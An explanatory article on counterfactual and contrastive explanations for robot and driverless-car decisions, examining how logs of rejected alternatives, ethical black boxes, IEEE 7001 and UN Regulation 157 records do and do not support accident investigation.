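# Counterfactual explanations for autonomous decisions: what alternatives a system should record and how they support incident review

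## Background: asking why a machine did one thing and not another

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an event by describing what would have had to be different for something else to happen. People give such explanations all the time ("if you had left ten minutes earlier, you would have caught the train"), and in the last decade or so machine learning researchers have built programs that generate them for other programs' decisions. They are also useful when a delivery robot or self-driving car is in an accident and investigators want to know why it acted as it did instead of taking a safer action, and whether the safer action would have prevented the harm.

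An invented case helps keep the questions separate. A small delivery robot crossing a street rolls down a dropped kerb into a cycle lane between the pavement and the traffic. It detects a van four seconds away on the road beyond and stops in the lane, because its planner (the part of the software that proposes movements and picks one) requires a five-second gap before crossing. A cyclist is 18 metres away when the robot stops. Three seconds later she rides into it and breaks her wrist. Instead of waiting, the robot could have crossed ahead of the van or reversed onto the pavement.

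### Fact and foil

The right answer to "Why did the robot wait in the cycle lane?" depends on what the questioner expected instead. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose essay *Contrastive Explanation* appeared in 1990, called what happened the *fact* and the alternative it is compared with the *foil*. A *contrastive question* includes both, in the form "Why this and not that?" The explanation may change if the foil does. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India and not other countries.

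The same applies to the kerb robot. The van being too close explains why the robot waited instead of crossing, but not why it waited instead of reversing, since a van that close is an equally good reason to back out of the road. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, gives a household example in which "she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil. The cause that explains why the robot waited instead of reversing is somewhere in its planner.

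Lipton also explains why foils are useful. Suppose a car belches black smoke and its owner receives a complete list of the causes. Many of them also cause the car to run, and removing one of those may only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car smokes instead of running normally is more useful for the repair. An accident investigator with a full trace of a robot's software is in much the same position as the car's owner.

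A foil can also be something that really happened elsewhere. An investigator might ask why this robot stopped in the lane when another of the same model, at the same kerb an hour earlier, stopped on the pavement. This comparison holds fixed everything the two runs share, including similarities nobody has noticed, which narrows the search to their differences. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the view that every why-question implies a foil. They argue that a plain "why did this happen?" calls for an unbroken causal chain over time. Accident reports usually present such a chain as a timeline, and readers start asking contrastive questions when something in it surprises them.

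An explanation of this kind needs a foil, and software often selects a poor one. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing methods commonly use the closest outcome that would alter the model's decision, which may not be the one the questioner had in mind. In the kerb accident, for example, a cyclist's lawyer might want to know why the robot did not reverse, but the program might explain at length why it did not cross.

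### What would have changed the decision

Early machine-learning work on counterfactual explanation dealt with websites and loans rather than driving. Martens and Provost looked for the words whose removal would stop a program from classifying a website as "adult". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) later made the idea general. In its main example, a bank's program refuses a loan to an applicant whose income is £30,000, but would have approved it had the income been £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without an explanation of how the program works internally.

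Their definition asks for changed values of some inputs, with all the others held constant, that would have produced a different result, and ideally for the smallest such change. To find it, a search program varies the inputs while leaving the trained model alone. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the actual inputs, *x′* for a candidate set of altered inputs and *y′* for the result one wants to reach. The search then looks for the *x′* that minimises

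λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises missing the desired result, and the search raises the weight λ until the miss is small enough. The second term penalises distance from what actually happened.

The counterfactual a search finds depends heavily on how it measures distance. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain squared distance, the search assigned students a race of 0.9 or −0.4, though only 0 and 1 were meaningful. It also altered earlier grades more readily than exam scores because grades have a smaller range. The researchers got sensible answers by forcing race to be 0 or 1 and dividing each change by how much that input typically varies in the data. There is no equally obvious way to scale changes for a robot. For example,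 it is unclear whether moving the van ten metres back is a smaller change than lowering the required gap by a second.

The same experiment supports a warning that matters more for accident review. Although a counterfactual that mentions an input is evidence that the input mattered, leaving an input out is not evidence either way. For black students the search changed race along with the exam score, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. For white students it changed only the exam score, though the network was the same. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell from "Had the van been six seconds away, the robot would have crossed" whether the robot had detected the cyclist, or whether detecting the cyclist would have made any difference.

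The term "counterfactual explanation" covers several distinct things. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) set out nine properties one might want in such explanations, prove that some combinations are impossible, and identify five types of explanation. Their running example is a program that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise.

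On a freezing day, the program picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If she had liked skiing, it would have picked the mountain. But liking skiing does not always rule out the cinema, since the program also picks it for a skier on a mild day. Hot weather would be a stronger reason, because it rules out the cinema whatever the friend likes. Amgoud and Cooper call both of these sufficient reasons, meaning something absent whose presence would have changed the result. A necessary reason is something present whose replacement by any other value would have changed the result. The heat is a necessary reason when the program picks the beach, but the reader on the freezing day has none. Sufficient and necessary reasons also have global versions, which concern everything the program assigns to a class, bringing the total to five types.

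Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce the weak kind of statement in the skiing example. The sentence about the van six seconds away is also weak. It holds when everything else is as recorded, but in rain the planner might have required a gap of seven seconds. An investigator who wants the feature without which the robot would not have waited, whatever replaced it, is looking for a necessary reason, and no method can guarantee finding one in every case. The proofs cover programs that classify inputs by a finite list of features, so they do not transfer directly to a planner that works with continuous speeds and positions, although the ambiguity in the word still applies there.

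### What would have changed the outcome

The examples so far are *decision counterfactuals*, which concern what the robot would have done in different circumstances. The injured cyclist may care more about an *outcome counterfactual*, which concerns what would have happened in the world if the robot had acted differently. For example, would it have hit her if it had reversed? The two kinds are easy to confuse. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of how robots explain themselves, lists "What if I had acted differently?" and "what if the state were different?" as questions on the same level of reasoning. Yet reversing plays a different part in each kind. In "why did it wait and not reverse?" it is the foil, an alternative output of the planner, while in the question about the collision it is the supposed cause.

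They also call for different equipment. For a decision counterfactual an investigator needs the robot's software and the inputs it received. She can feed the recorded inputs back in with the van moved to six seconds away, a procedure called *replay*, and see whether the robot crosses. No knowledge of vans comes into it. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about their own statements, which describe only what a system "believes" and hold even where the belief is false. If the van was a stray reflection in a shop window, it remains true that the robot would have crossed without it. (This holds for one decision at a time. Once the replayed robot moves off, the recorded camera images no longer match where it is.)

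The robot's software cannot determine whether reversing would have saved the cyclist. That requires a model of the world that includes how fast the robot reverses, how fast she was riding, and what she would have done on seeing it move. If the robot needs half a second to engage reverse and then two seconds to clear the lane, a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second covers the 18 metres in three seconds and arrives half a second after the lane clears. Above 7.2 metres per second, she arrives before it is clear.

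That calculation is a *causal model*, a set of variables and functions that define how they depend on each other. In the version by Halpern and Pearl, which Miller recommends to readers in artificial intelligence, some variables get their values from outside the model (the van's distance, the cyclist's speed) and the rest get theirs from functions. One function sets the robot's action to "wait" when the van is under five seconds away. Another makes a collision occur if the robot is still in the lane when the cyclist arrives. To find out what would have happened if the robot had reversed, one replaces the first function with the fixed action "reverse", keeps the outside values as they were on the day, and recomputes the rest.

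Setting a variable to a value differs from looking up cases where it happened to have that value. For example, robots that reverse at kerbs may do so mostly on quiet streets, which would partly explain their low collision rate. Marfil and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, in which *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* given that one observes *x*, and *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* given that one sets *x*.

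How firmly an investigator can state the result depends on the difference between "would" and "might". The philosopher David Lewis, in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973), explained that difference using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Roughly, "if the robot had reversed, she would have passed safely" is true if she passes safely in all the worlds where the robot reverses and which otherwise differ least from ours. "She might have passed safely" requires only that she does so in some of them. Perhaps seeing the robot move backwards would have made her brake, or perhaps she would have swerved towards the van. If nothing about her or the street settles which, no one can truthfully say more than "might". An investigator who does not know her speed, however, is missing a fact that a better sensor could have recorded. In accident reports, investigators tend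 to write "might" in both situations, although better data would help only in the second.

Outcome counterfactuals matter to lawyers because of the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Miller traces the idea to Hume, as Lewis read him. At 6 metres per second, the robot's waiting counts as a cause if the alternative is reversing. If the alternative is crossing, the cyclist may escape and the van may hit the robot or swerve to avoid it, so applying the test requires specifying what the robot would have done instead of waiting. The test also counts many other things as causes, including the customer's order that put the robot in the street and the cyclist's choice of route. It gives the wrong answer in some cases where another cause would have brought about the same harm anyway, a difficulty that comes up again with the fatal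 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Which alternatives count

The robot's failure to reverse is the absence of an action. As Lavelle, Botterill and Lock observe in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, people ordinarily explain events by such absences. But there are a great many to choose from. The robot also failed to jump, and no passer-by lifted it out of the lane. An investigator needs a way to decide which missing actions to ask about, and there are at least four sets of candidates.

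*Rejected alternatives* are the actions that the system generated and evaluated at the time and did not choose. *Available alternatives* are those the machine could physically have taken, whether or not its software evaluated them. Then there are the actions that traffic law and the operator's own rules permitted, and the ones that a reasonable designer would have provided. For the kerb robot, with some invented rules and equipment, they come out like this:

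| Action | Evaluated and rejected | Physically available | Permitted | A reasonable designer would have provided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross ahead of the van | Yes | Yes | No, robots must give way | No |
| Reverse onto the pavement | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Drive along the cycle lane | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sound a warning while waiting | No | No, it has no buzzer | Yes | Perhaps |

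No set contains all the others. The planner evaluated crossing, which the rules forbade, but not reversing, which they allowed. The buzzer was not available on the day, but its absence may be the manufacturer's worst mistake. The last column is the only one that data from the robot cannot fill in, because it requires a *comparator*, another system or standard of conduct to measure the robot against.

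Suppose the robot keeps a log of the actions it rejects, as a few robots do. For the moment it stopped, the log has one line for "wait", chosen with a penalty score of 2, and one for "cross", rejected with a penalty of 9 because the gap was four seconds. Someone who reads only this will conclude that the robot had two options and took the safer one. Reversing isn't listed because the planner never generated it. The log would look the same if the planner had no reversing manoeuvre, or if it had one but discarded it before scoring because mud covered the rear camera.

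To tell these apart, the investigator needs a list of the manoeuvres this version of the planner could propose, with the conditions for proposing each. Replay can help with the muddy camera, since the software may generate and choose the reversing manoeuvre when given a clean rear image. If the planner has no reversing manoeuvre, no change to the van, the cyclist or the camera will make the robot reverse, and the only true decision counterfactual about reversing begins "had the software been different".

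## TRACE: a warehouse robot that logs the actions it rejected

The most direct way to give accident investigators a record of alternatives is to have the robot log them as it decides. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), a framework that does this ten times a second. In its motivating case, which resembles that of the kerb robot, a warehouse robot stops unexpectedly and a worker collides with it. Investigators can see that a neural network produced a stop command but not what evidence led to it.

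### The record of one decision

TRACE divides the robot's decision-making into four layers, each of which adds to the log. The perception layer turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with an identifier, a position, a confidence for every class it might belong to ("pedestrian", "forklift"), and a list of the sensors that contributed to the detection, with their weights. The belief layer joins the objects into a graph and adds things no sensor detects directly, such as a pedestrian's intentions or a blocked aisle. Every inferred item links to the observations behind it, so an investigator who finds "aisle blocked" in the log can trace it to particular laser readings.

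The action layer proposes several actions and picks one. Its output has four parts:

⟨command, alternatives considered, rationale, counterfactual conditions⟩

The last layer compares the robot's actions with its plan and writes a timestamped record of the objects, the beliefs, the chosen action, any deviation from the plan, and warning flags.

In Temel's example, the robot detects a worker at 1.5 metres and selects STOP. The log's rationale lists that distance and a collision risk of 0.70. It is followed by two counterfactual conditions, under which the robot would have selected SLOW if the distance had been 2.0 metres or more, and CONTINUE if the collision risk had been below 0.2. The log also records the steps from laser scan to point cluster, pedestrian classification, distance estimate, risk and action.

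A reviewer can check this record against other evidence. If a ceiling camera shows that the worker was actually three metres away, the robot measured the distance wrongly, and its stopping rule may be fine.

However, the two conditions are harder to interpret than they look. The robot computes the risk from the distance, so moving the worker changes both. If the worker had been 2.5 metres away and the risk 0.1, one condition would give SLOW and the other CONTINUE. If the risk had been 0.1 with the worker still at 1.5 metres, the log, taken literally, implies that the robot would have continued with someone inside its two-metre safety threshold, which may not be true. To find out, the reviewer needs the rule that combines distance and risk, but TRACE's record has no field for that rule or for the software version. Without the version, she may not know after a few updates which thresholds applied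 that day.

Temel also doesn't explain how the robot works out the conditions. If the planner uses explicit rules, the robot can copy the thresholds from them and log a *faithful explanation*, one that gives the actual basis for the decision. But Temel intends TRACE to work with learned components too. If a neural network chose the action, it may contain no two-metre threshold to copy, and someone would have to try different distances to find where the output changes. Without that test, the logged condition is only a plausible reason for the decision.

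Like the kerb robot's log, this log lists only the actions the planner generated. The robot carries on under both SLOW and CONTINUE, so the entry doesn't show why it didn't back away.

### Measuring whether a log is complete

Temel scores the logs with three measures. *Evidence traceability* is the share of the factors behind a decision *d* that a documented chain connects to a sensor reading:

ET(*d*) = (factors in *d* with a documented chain to a sensor reading) ÷ (all factors in *d*)

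A partial version gives credit for incomplete chains, so a factor with two of its three levels documented counts as two-thirds. *Temporal continuity* is the share of a period, from *t*₁ to *t*₂, that has no gaps in the log:

TC = 1 − (total length of gaps) ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

*Decision reconstructability* is meant to capture whether an independent engineer could tell what the robot did, what else it considered, and why it preferred its choice:

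DR(*d*) = **1**[action in log] × **1**[alternatives in log] × **1**[rationale in log]

Each **1**[…] equals 1 if the entry exists and 0 if it doesn't, so a decision scores either 1 or 0.

The reconstructability formula checks only that the entries are there. A robot that wrote "collision risk 0.70" beside every stop would score 100%, even if a faulty wheel sensor had caused half of the stops. The formula also leaves out the counterfactual conditions, so a robot that recorded none could still score 100%. Temel computes all three measures from the log alone, so a factor that influenced the decision but was never logged is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the traceability score.

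### Fifty seconds in a simulated warehouse

To test the framework, Temel wrote a simulation of a robot in a warehouse 50 metres by 30, with a laser scanner, a camera and ultrasonic sensors. The robot went through five scenarios:

- a clear path
- a pedestrian crossing at medium distance
- a pedestrian closer than two metres
- several pedestrians
- a forklift on a collision course

Each scenario lasted 100 decision cycles, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The simulation also injected failures. The laser was unavailable 2% of the time and the camera 12%. In addition, 3% of evidence links were corrupted, 2% of writes to the causal graph failed, and 2% of rationales lost their endings. Counterfactual generation timed out in 2.5% of cases.

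Temel reports 98.6% traceability, 99.0% continuity and 98.1% reconstructability, at a cost of about 0.12 milliseconds per decision. (The paper puts the cost at roughly 1% of the available time. A cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, so it is nearer 0.1%.)

The reconstructability result mostly reflects the failure rates that Temel put into the simulation. If 2% of records lose part of the rationale and 2.5% lose their counterfactuals, about 4.5% should be incomplete, or 22 in 500, and Temel counts 23. The simulation cannot show what the rates would be on a real robot.

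The figures also disagree with one another:

| Measure | Headline figure | Average of the five scenarios | Failures counted, out of 500 | What that count implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | 98.6% | 98.6% | 7 | 98.6%, if all 7 were wholly untraceable |
| Temporal continuity | 99.0% | 99.8% | 5 | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | 98.1% | 98.1% | 23 | 95.4% |

The reconstructability row is the least consistent. Twenty-three failures in 500 decisions leave 95.4%, almost three points below the headline figure. That figure is the average of the scenario scores, some of which are impossible. Temel gives 96.6% for the clear path, but scoring each of 100 decisions as 0 or 1 can only produce a whole percentage. Perhaps the headline figure counts only the damaged rationales, as the formula suggests, while the 23 failures include the missing counterfactuals. That would explain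 the gap between the two totals, but not the fractional scores. Temel says the simulation code is available, so someone could run it to settle the matter.

The paper also compares TRACE with LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output, and with attention weights, which set how much some neural networks draw on each input. Temel estimated their traceability scores, between 20% and 35%, from what each method is designed to produce, and did not run them in the warehouse. None of them logs decisions, so they were bound to score badly on log completeness. A more informative comparison would be with an ordinary robot log that includes the sensor data and software version, which investigators could replay.

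No investigator took part, as Temel acknowledges, so the results don't show that the records help anyone. One could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same staged accident, one group with TRACE records and the other with ordinary logs, and comparing how many in each find the planted fault.

*Brain API* (2026) reports a more demanding test of a log, from outside robotics. It describes control software that chooses which of several services should carry out a request, and records the candidates, their ranking and the reasons for rejecting the candidates it did not choose. The evaluators used only this record to answer six questions that an auditor might ask, including what else the software considered and whether an acceptable alternative was available. For the hardest question, they checked whether the highest-ranked candidate that had passed the rules matched the actual choice,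 and it did in all ten decisions. Only two of the six questions could be answered from a conventional log of requests admitted and refused.

That check catches a record whose stated scores don't lead to the stated choice, which TRACE's measure would miss. It doesn't catch a wrong score, because the resulting choice is still consistent with that score. The prototype also answered all six questions without recording the circumstances in which it made its decisions, which an investigator of a robot accident would want first.

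### Explaining a refusal to the person standing there

A worker beside a stopped robot has much the same questions as an investigator, plus one about when it will start again. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, propose a robot that answers by consulting its own safety rules. At each moment, it records three things:

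*D* = {*S*, *u*, *C*}

*S* is the state, which covers the people nearby, the robot, the surroundings and the safety limits in force, such as a minimum distance. *u* is the behaviour the robot adopted, and *C* is the set of safety rules that were active at that moment. Before the robot acts, a safety controller checks the action its task planner proposed against the limits and substitutes a safer action if the proposed one breaks any.

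If the worker asks "Why did you stop?", the robot looks up the rule in *C*. If the worker asks "Why didn't you continue lifting?", it checks that action against the limits and names the one it would break. To answer "What if I step back?", it copies the state, moves the worker in the copy, and applies the same rules to see whether work could resume. The limits stay fixed, so nobody can persuade the robot to relax them.

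This record has no list of alternatives, because the robot can test one when somebody asks. It could explain why it ruled out an action that its planner never proposed, provided the safety rules cover that action. The record also keeps the limits themselves, which TRACE's doesn't. But the robot can explain only refusals on safety grounds, so it would have no rule to cite if it rejected a route for being longer.

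Xu and colleagues tested the design on a worked example with a few hand-written rules, without a physical robot or users. In the example, a robot carrying a steel beam pauses because a forklift is blocking its view. A worker asks what would happen if he guided it past. The robot offers to follow him if he stays within one metre on its right, and he agrees. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the robot stops because a worker has come within 1.5 metres. If that limit still applies, guiding the robot from one metre away should make it stop, unless manual guidance takes priority. The example rules include guidance as a separate mode but don't give the order of priority. They also call for a pause when visibility is too low, but in a second example the robot slows down instead. Such mistakes are easy to make when writing a counterfactual by hand, and running the rules on the altered state should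 expose them.

### Hundreds of alternatives per decision

TRACE's example has two alternatives to stopping, but robots already in use may consider hundreds. DWB is a planner in ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software. Nav2, the project that maintains ROS's navigation software, traces DWB to David Lu at the warehouse-robot company Locus Robotics. Several times a second, DWB generates many short movements, and small programs called critics score each one on criteria such as closeness to obstacles or distance from the planned path. DWB adds up the weighted scores and picks the movement with the best total.

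It can also report everything it rejected. ROS Index's catalogue page for the package, *dwb_local_planner*, gives a message format that includes every candidate movement, each critic's score for it, and the total. According to Nav2's *Publisher* settings, the robot publishes this evaluation by default for other programs to read or record. The viewer in ROS Index's *rqt_dwb_plugin* opens a recording and lists the candidates in order of score. The original package dates from 2020 at the latest, so logging rejected alternatives is older than TRACE. TRACE adds the conditions for switching and the links back to sensor evidence.

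The example configuration in Nav2's *DWB Controller* guide has the robot decide 20 times a second among about 400 candidate movements, which combine 20 forward speeds with 20 rates of turn. Seven critics score each candidate. The lowest forward speed is zero, so none of the candidates reverses the robot. If the kerb robot had used these settings, its log would contain hundreds of rejected alternatives but not reversing, which was the one that mattered. An investigator would have to look in the configuration file to find out why it was missing.

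By default, Nav2 is set to "stop evaluating scores after best score is found". This probably leaves some rejected movements with only partial totals. If so, a reviewer could not safely rank one rejected movement against another.

### Storage, and decisions that matter later

Temel estimates that a TRACE record takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. A robot that makes ten decisions a second around the clock makes 864,000 a day, which produces between 1.7 and 4.2 gigabytes of records. Using the EU AI Act's six-month retention period and assuming a fleet of 100,000 robots, Temel calculates a total of more than 30 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That total assumes the smallest records, and 5-kilobyte records would take about 76 petabytes.

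Even the larger figure is based on short lists of alternatives. In the DWB example, 400 candidates with seven scores each, at four bytes a score, take up 11 kilobytes per decision, not counting the movements themselves. At 20 decisions a second, that is about 19 gigabytes a day. Temel expects compression to reduce the 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5, mainly because consecutive records are so similar, but describes this as a projection that needs testing.

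To save more space, Temel proposes *tiered storage*. The operator keeps every record in full for 24 hours, then keeps flagged decisions complete and reduces routine ones to summaries. A compressed archive holds what the law requires. If a robot hits someone in the afternoon and investigators secure the data that evening, they have the full record of every decision from the hours before.

People who run large computer systems face a similar difficulty, since it isn't practical to keep a detailed trace of every request and they can't tell in advance which ones will go wrong. In *The Benefit of Hindsight*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) built a system that records everything in local memory and saves a trace only when a trigger, such as an error code or a very slow response, marks it as interesting. The system eventually overwrites the rest. They compare it to a dashcam that saves the last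 hour of footage after a jolt. They argue that the system needs to hold unsaved traces for only tens of seconds, because the problems they target quickly show symptoms that software can detect.

TRACE's 24 hours are long by comparison and should be enough for most collisions, but some bad decisions produce no jolt. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed stopped school buses at least 20 times from August 2025 onwards, according to the school district. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the bus drivers had not notified the district. The district found the violations in footage from cameras on the buses, which it reviewed only because of a similar incident in Atlanta. In several of the videos, the cars keep accelerating past the bus while children are getting on or off.

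Under TRACE's schedule, the records of those cars would probably have counted as routine, because the cars hit nothing, didn't brake hard, and were running software that had presumably determined they could go. The full record would have been gone by the time anyone looked at the footage. In a later case, it might have been kept. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. An operator could easily set a flag for every call to a remote assistant, but it is much harder to write one that detects when a car has failed to recognise a reason to stop.

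A longer first tier would help somewhat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, keep complete logs for a default period, or longer if an investigation needs them. Someone still has to notice the problem before the default period ends.

If a summary keeps "CONTINUE" but drops the alternatives, an investigator months later can't tell whether the car considered and rejected stopping for the bus or never considered it. The operator could instead keep the inputs and the software version so that the investigator could compute the alternatives, but camera and laser data take up far more space than a 5-kilobyte record.

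## What recorder standards and laws require a machine to keep

TRACE is one researcher's proposal, and no manufacturer has to adopt it. What most robots and cars record depends on the applicable standards and laws. None of the rules described here requires a list of rejected alternatives, but some require a record of the reason for a decision or of the software version. Either would help an investigator work out the alternatives.

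### A flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots carry an equivalent to continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal state. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put such a robot into use without one.

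The recorder holds three types of record. One *meta data* record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. One *data data* record gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest of the memory holds *robot data* records, which describe what the robot sensed and did. Once the memory is full, each new robot data record overwrites the oldest. The draft has no rule for stopping the overwriting after an accident, so a robot that stays switched on will keep overwriting older evidence.

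Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues would like robots to use the stored data to answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that a robot reading its own recorder would break the one-way rule.

A robot record can include motor commands, sensor readings, camera frames, sound and typed or spoken instructions. One field, labelled *decC*, stores a decision as a four-digit code, which the manufacturer may follow with a reason in words. In the draft's example, two of a small wheeled robot's eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, and the other six read 0.05. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". According to a comment, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right.

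An investigator can check that reason against the sensor readings in the same record. But the record doesn't show why the robot turned instead of stopping. An obstacle is an equally good reason to stop, and the draft has no field for the options the robot considered. A manufacturer could put them in a field that the draft leaves free for manufacturers' own use, but another manufacturer might use the same field for something else.

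The only required fields in a robot record are housekeeping items such as the time and a checksum, a number that helps detect corrupted data. Even the decision field is optional. The robot's version number is also optional and belongs in the single meta data record, so it doesn't show which software was running at each decision.

The suggested recording intervals would also be too long for the kerb accident. The draft proposes recording motors and short-range sensors about every two seconds and a camera frame about every ten. The cyclist hit the robot three seconds after it stopped, and at 6 metres per second she would have covered 12 metres between sensor records. The recorder would probably have no picture of her approaching.

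### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the research project that developed the recorder, planned to test it by staging accidents with real robots and volunteers. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for one of these accidents but reports no results. In a studio fitted out as an assisted-living flat, an actor would play an 85-year-old woman who lives alone with a robot. A neighbour and then a paramedic would find her on the floor. Both would know that it was a role play, but not that there would be an accident. Investigators would then have one day to work out what had happened from the recorder's data and the witnesses' written statements.

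In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues worked through a similar story on paper using *why-because analysis*. In this method, investigators draw a graph linking each event to its causes and can check each link with the but-for test. The graph also includes "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't.

In the story, a woman called Rose climbs on a chair, slips and can't get up, and her robot fails to raise the alarm. Its recorder has no entry for the fall. The data shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's other sensors, and repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection. The robot's own sensors were also producing bad data, probably because a cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant.

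The disinfectant damage to the sensors fails the but-for test, because the robot couldn't have raised the alarm without the hub even if the cleaner had left the sensors alone. The damage was still worth fixing, and the investigators recommend that the cleaner stop using disinfectant on the robot.

The investigators also recommend a backup connection, so that the robot can alert a maintenance engineer instead of asking Rose for help. They had to think of this option themselves, because the robot had no equipment for it and a log of rejected alternatives would not have included it.

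*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that the project staged in February 2024 with a different machine. Paul, a warehouse worker, is wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms when he scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls. Later, Paul is lifting boxes alone when one hits him in the face. He claims that the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands.

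Two volunteer investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people, and then examined the recorder's data, which consisted of 12 values stored once a second. Every value went to zero at the time of Paul's accident, which showed that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had arranged. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, so Paul might not have pushed Mike. But a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the recorder, and the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion.

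Neither investigator was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. A row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, so the debriefing produced a proposal for a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the machine is on and working. In hindsight, the investigators thought they should have read the data before interviewing the witnesses, but they also saw a risk in doing so, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

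The trial is good evidence that a basic recorder can help establish that a machine lost power. It's a poor test of decision records, since the exoskeleton made no choice that anyone needed to explain. No second team investigated the same accident without the recorder, so it isn't clear how much the data added to the interviews. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the project's investigation framework, which probably made him better prepared than most outsiders.

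### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The engineering body IEEE has a published standard that covers reasons as well as events. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), numbered 7001, sets levels of transparency that engineers can test. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft version, explains that there are separate levels for five groups of people, including users and accident investigators. In abbreviated form, these are the levels for investigators of robot accidents:

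1. The robot has a device that captures the situation around it and can play it back.
2. It logs sensor inputs, user commands and movements, with the date and time.
3. The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log also includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers provide tools for visualising the log.

Each level includes the ones below it. The exoskeleton investigators wanted the tools in level 5. Level 4 is hard to reach because the logger needs access to parts of the control software that manufacturers don't normally open to other programs. No level mentions alternatives, and a record containing only "obstacle detected" would seem to satisfy the requirement to record a reason.

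The levels for users are closer to counterfactual explanation. At level 3 the robot has a "why did you just do that?" function, and at level 4 a "what would you do if...?" function. A user might ask a care robot what it would do if she fell, and it could answer much as Xu and colleagues' robot answers "What if I step back?" The levels don't require the robot to answer what-if questions about a past decision, or questions such as "Why didn't you reverse?"

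Designers choose which levels to aim for, preferably after assessing the risks. Under the draft, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Level 1 for users requires a manual explaining how the robot will behave, so a robot with such a manual and no recorder could comply.

### Recorders in automated cars

According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple event recorders in driverless cars have shown investigators what went wrong but not why. The main international rule has the same limitation. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires a *data storage system for automated driving*, which makes an entry when any of the following happens:

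- the system switches on or off, including how the driver took over (for example, by braking or steering)
- the system asks the driver to take over, with a cause such as a planned event, an absent driver or a failure
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the crash recorder triggers, or the car detects a collision
- the system starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as slowing to a stop because nobody has taken over
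- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure

Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second, and a reason from the regulation's list where there is one. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running, which neither TRACE nor the ethical black box guarantees. But the storage system doesn't have to keep any sensor data, so investigators can't replay the decision from its entries. The car's crash recorder keeps speed, braking and similar measurements for a few seconds around a collision, but it doesn't have to keep camera images.

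Suppose a car with one of these systems runs into a stationary lorry without braking. The entries would show that the system was on and that no emergency manoeuvre started before the collision. They would be the same whether the system failed to detect the lorry, misclassified it as a bridge, or evaluated braking and rejected it. The recorded timing would also be rough. At 60 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the original version of the regulation allowed, the car travels almost 17 metres in a second.

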